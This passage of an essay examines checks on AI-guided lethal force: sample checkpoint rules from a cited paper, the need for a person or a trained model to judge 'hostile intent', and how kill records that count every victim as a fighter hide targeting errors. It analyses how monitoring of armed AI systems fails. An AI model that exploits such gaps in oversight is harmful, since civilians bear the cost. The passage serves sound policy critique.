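The officer and the final check would need to judge intent. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes sample rules for AI-assisted security at a checkpoint. They forbid lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and require defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous. If the system suspects that non-combatants are present, it should only observe and report. The rules are sensible, but a munition that followed them in a town would almost never attack. No simple program can evaluate "hostile intent", so the monitor would have to rely on a person or another trained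 model. The final check would also have to recognise a man who is surrendering or already wounded, which it could not do by comparing him with the picture the officer approved.

Even the record would lose much of its use. The wreckage of a vehicle usually shows whether it was a radar, but after a strike on a man in ordinary clothes, there may be nothing at the site to show whether he was a fighter. If the army counts every man it kills as a fighter, its records will list none of those attacks as mistakes. It then can't measure how many wrong attacks its checks let through, or notice when that number rises.
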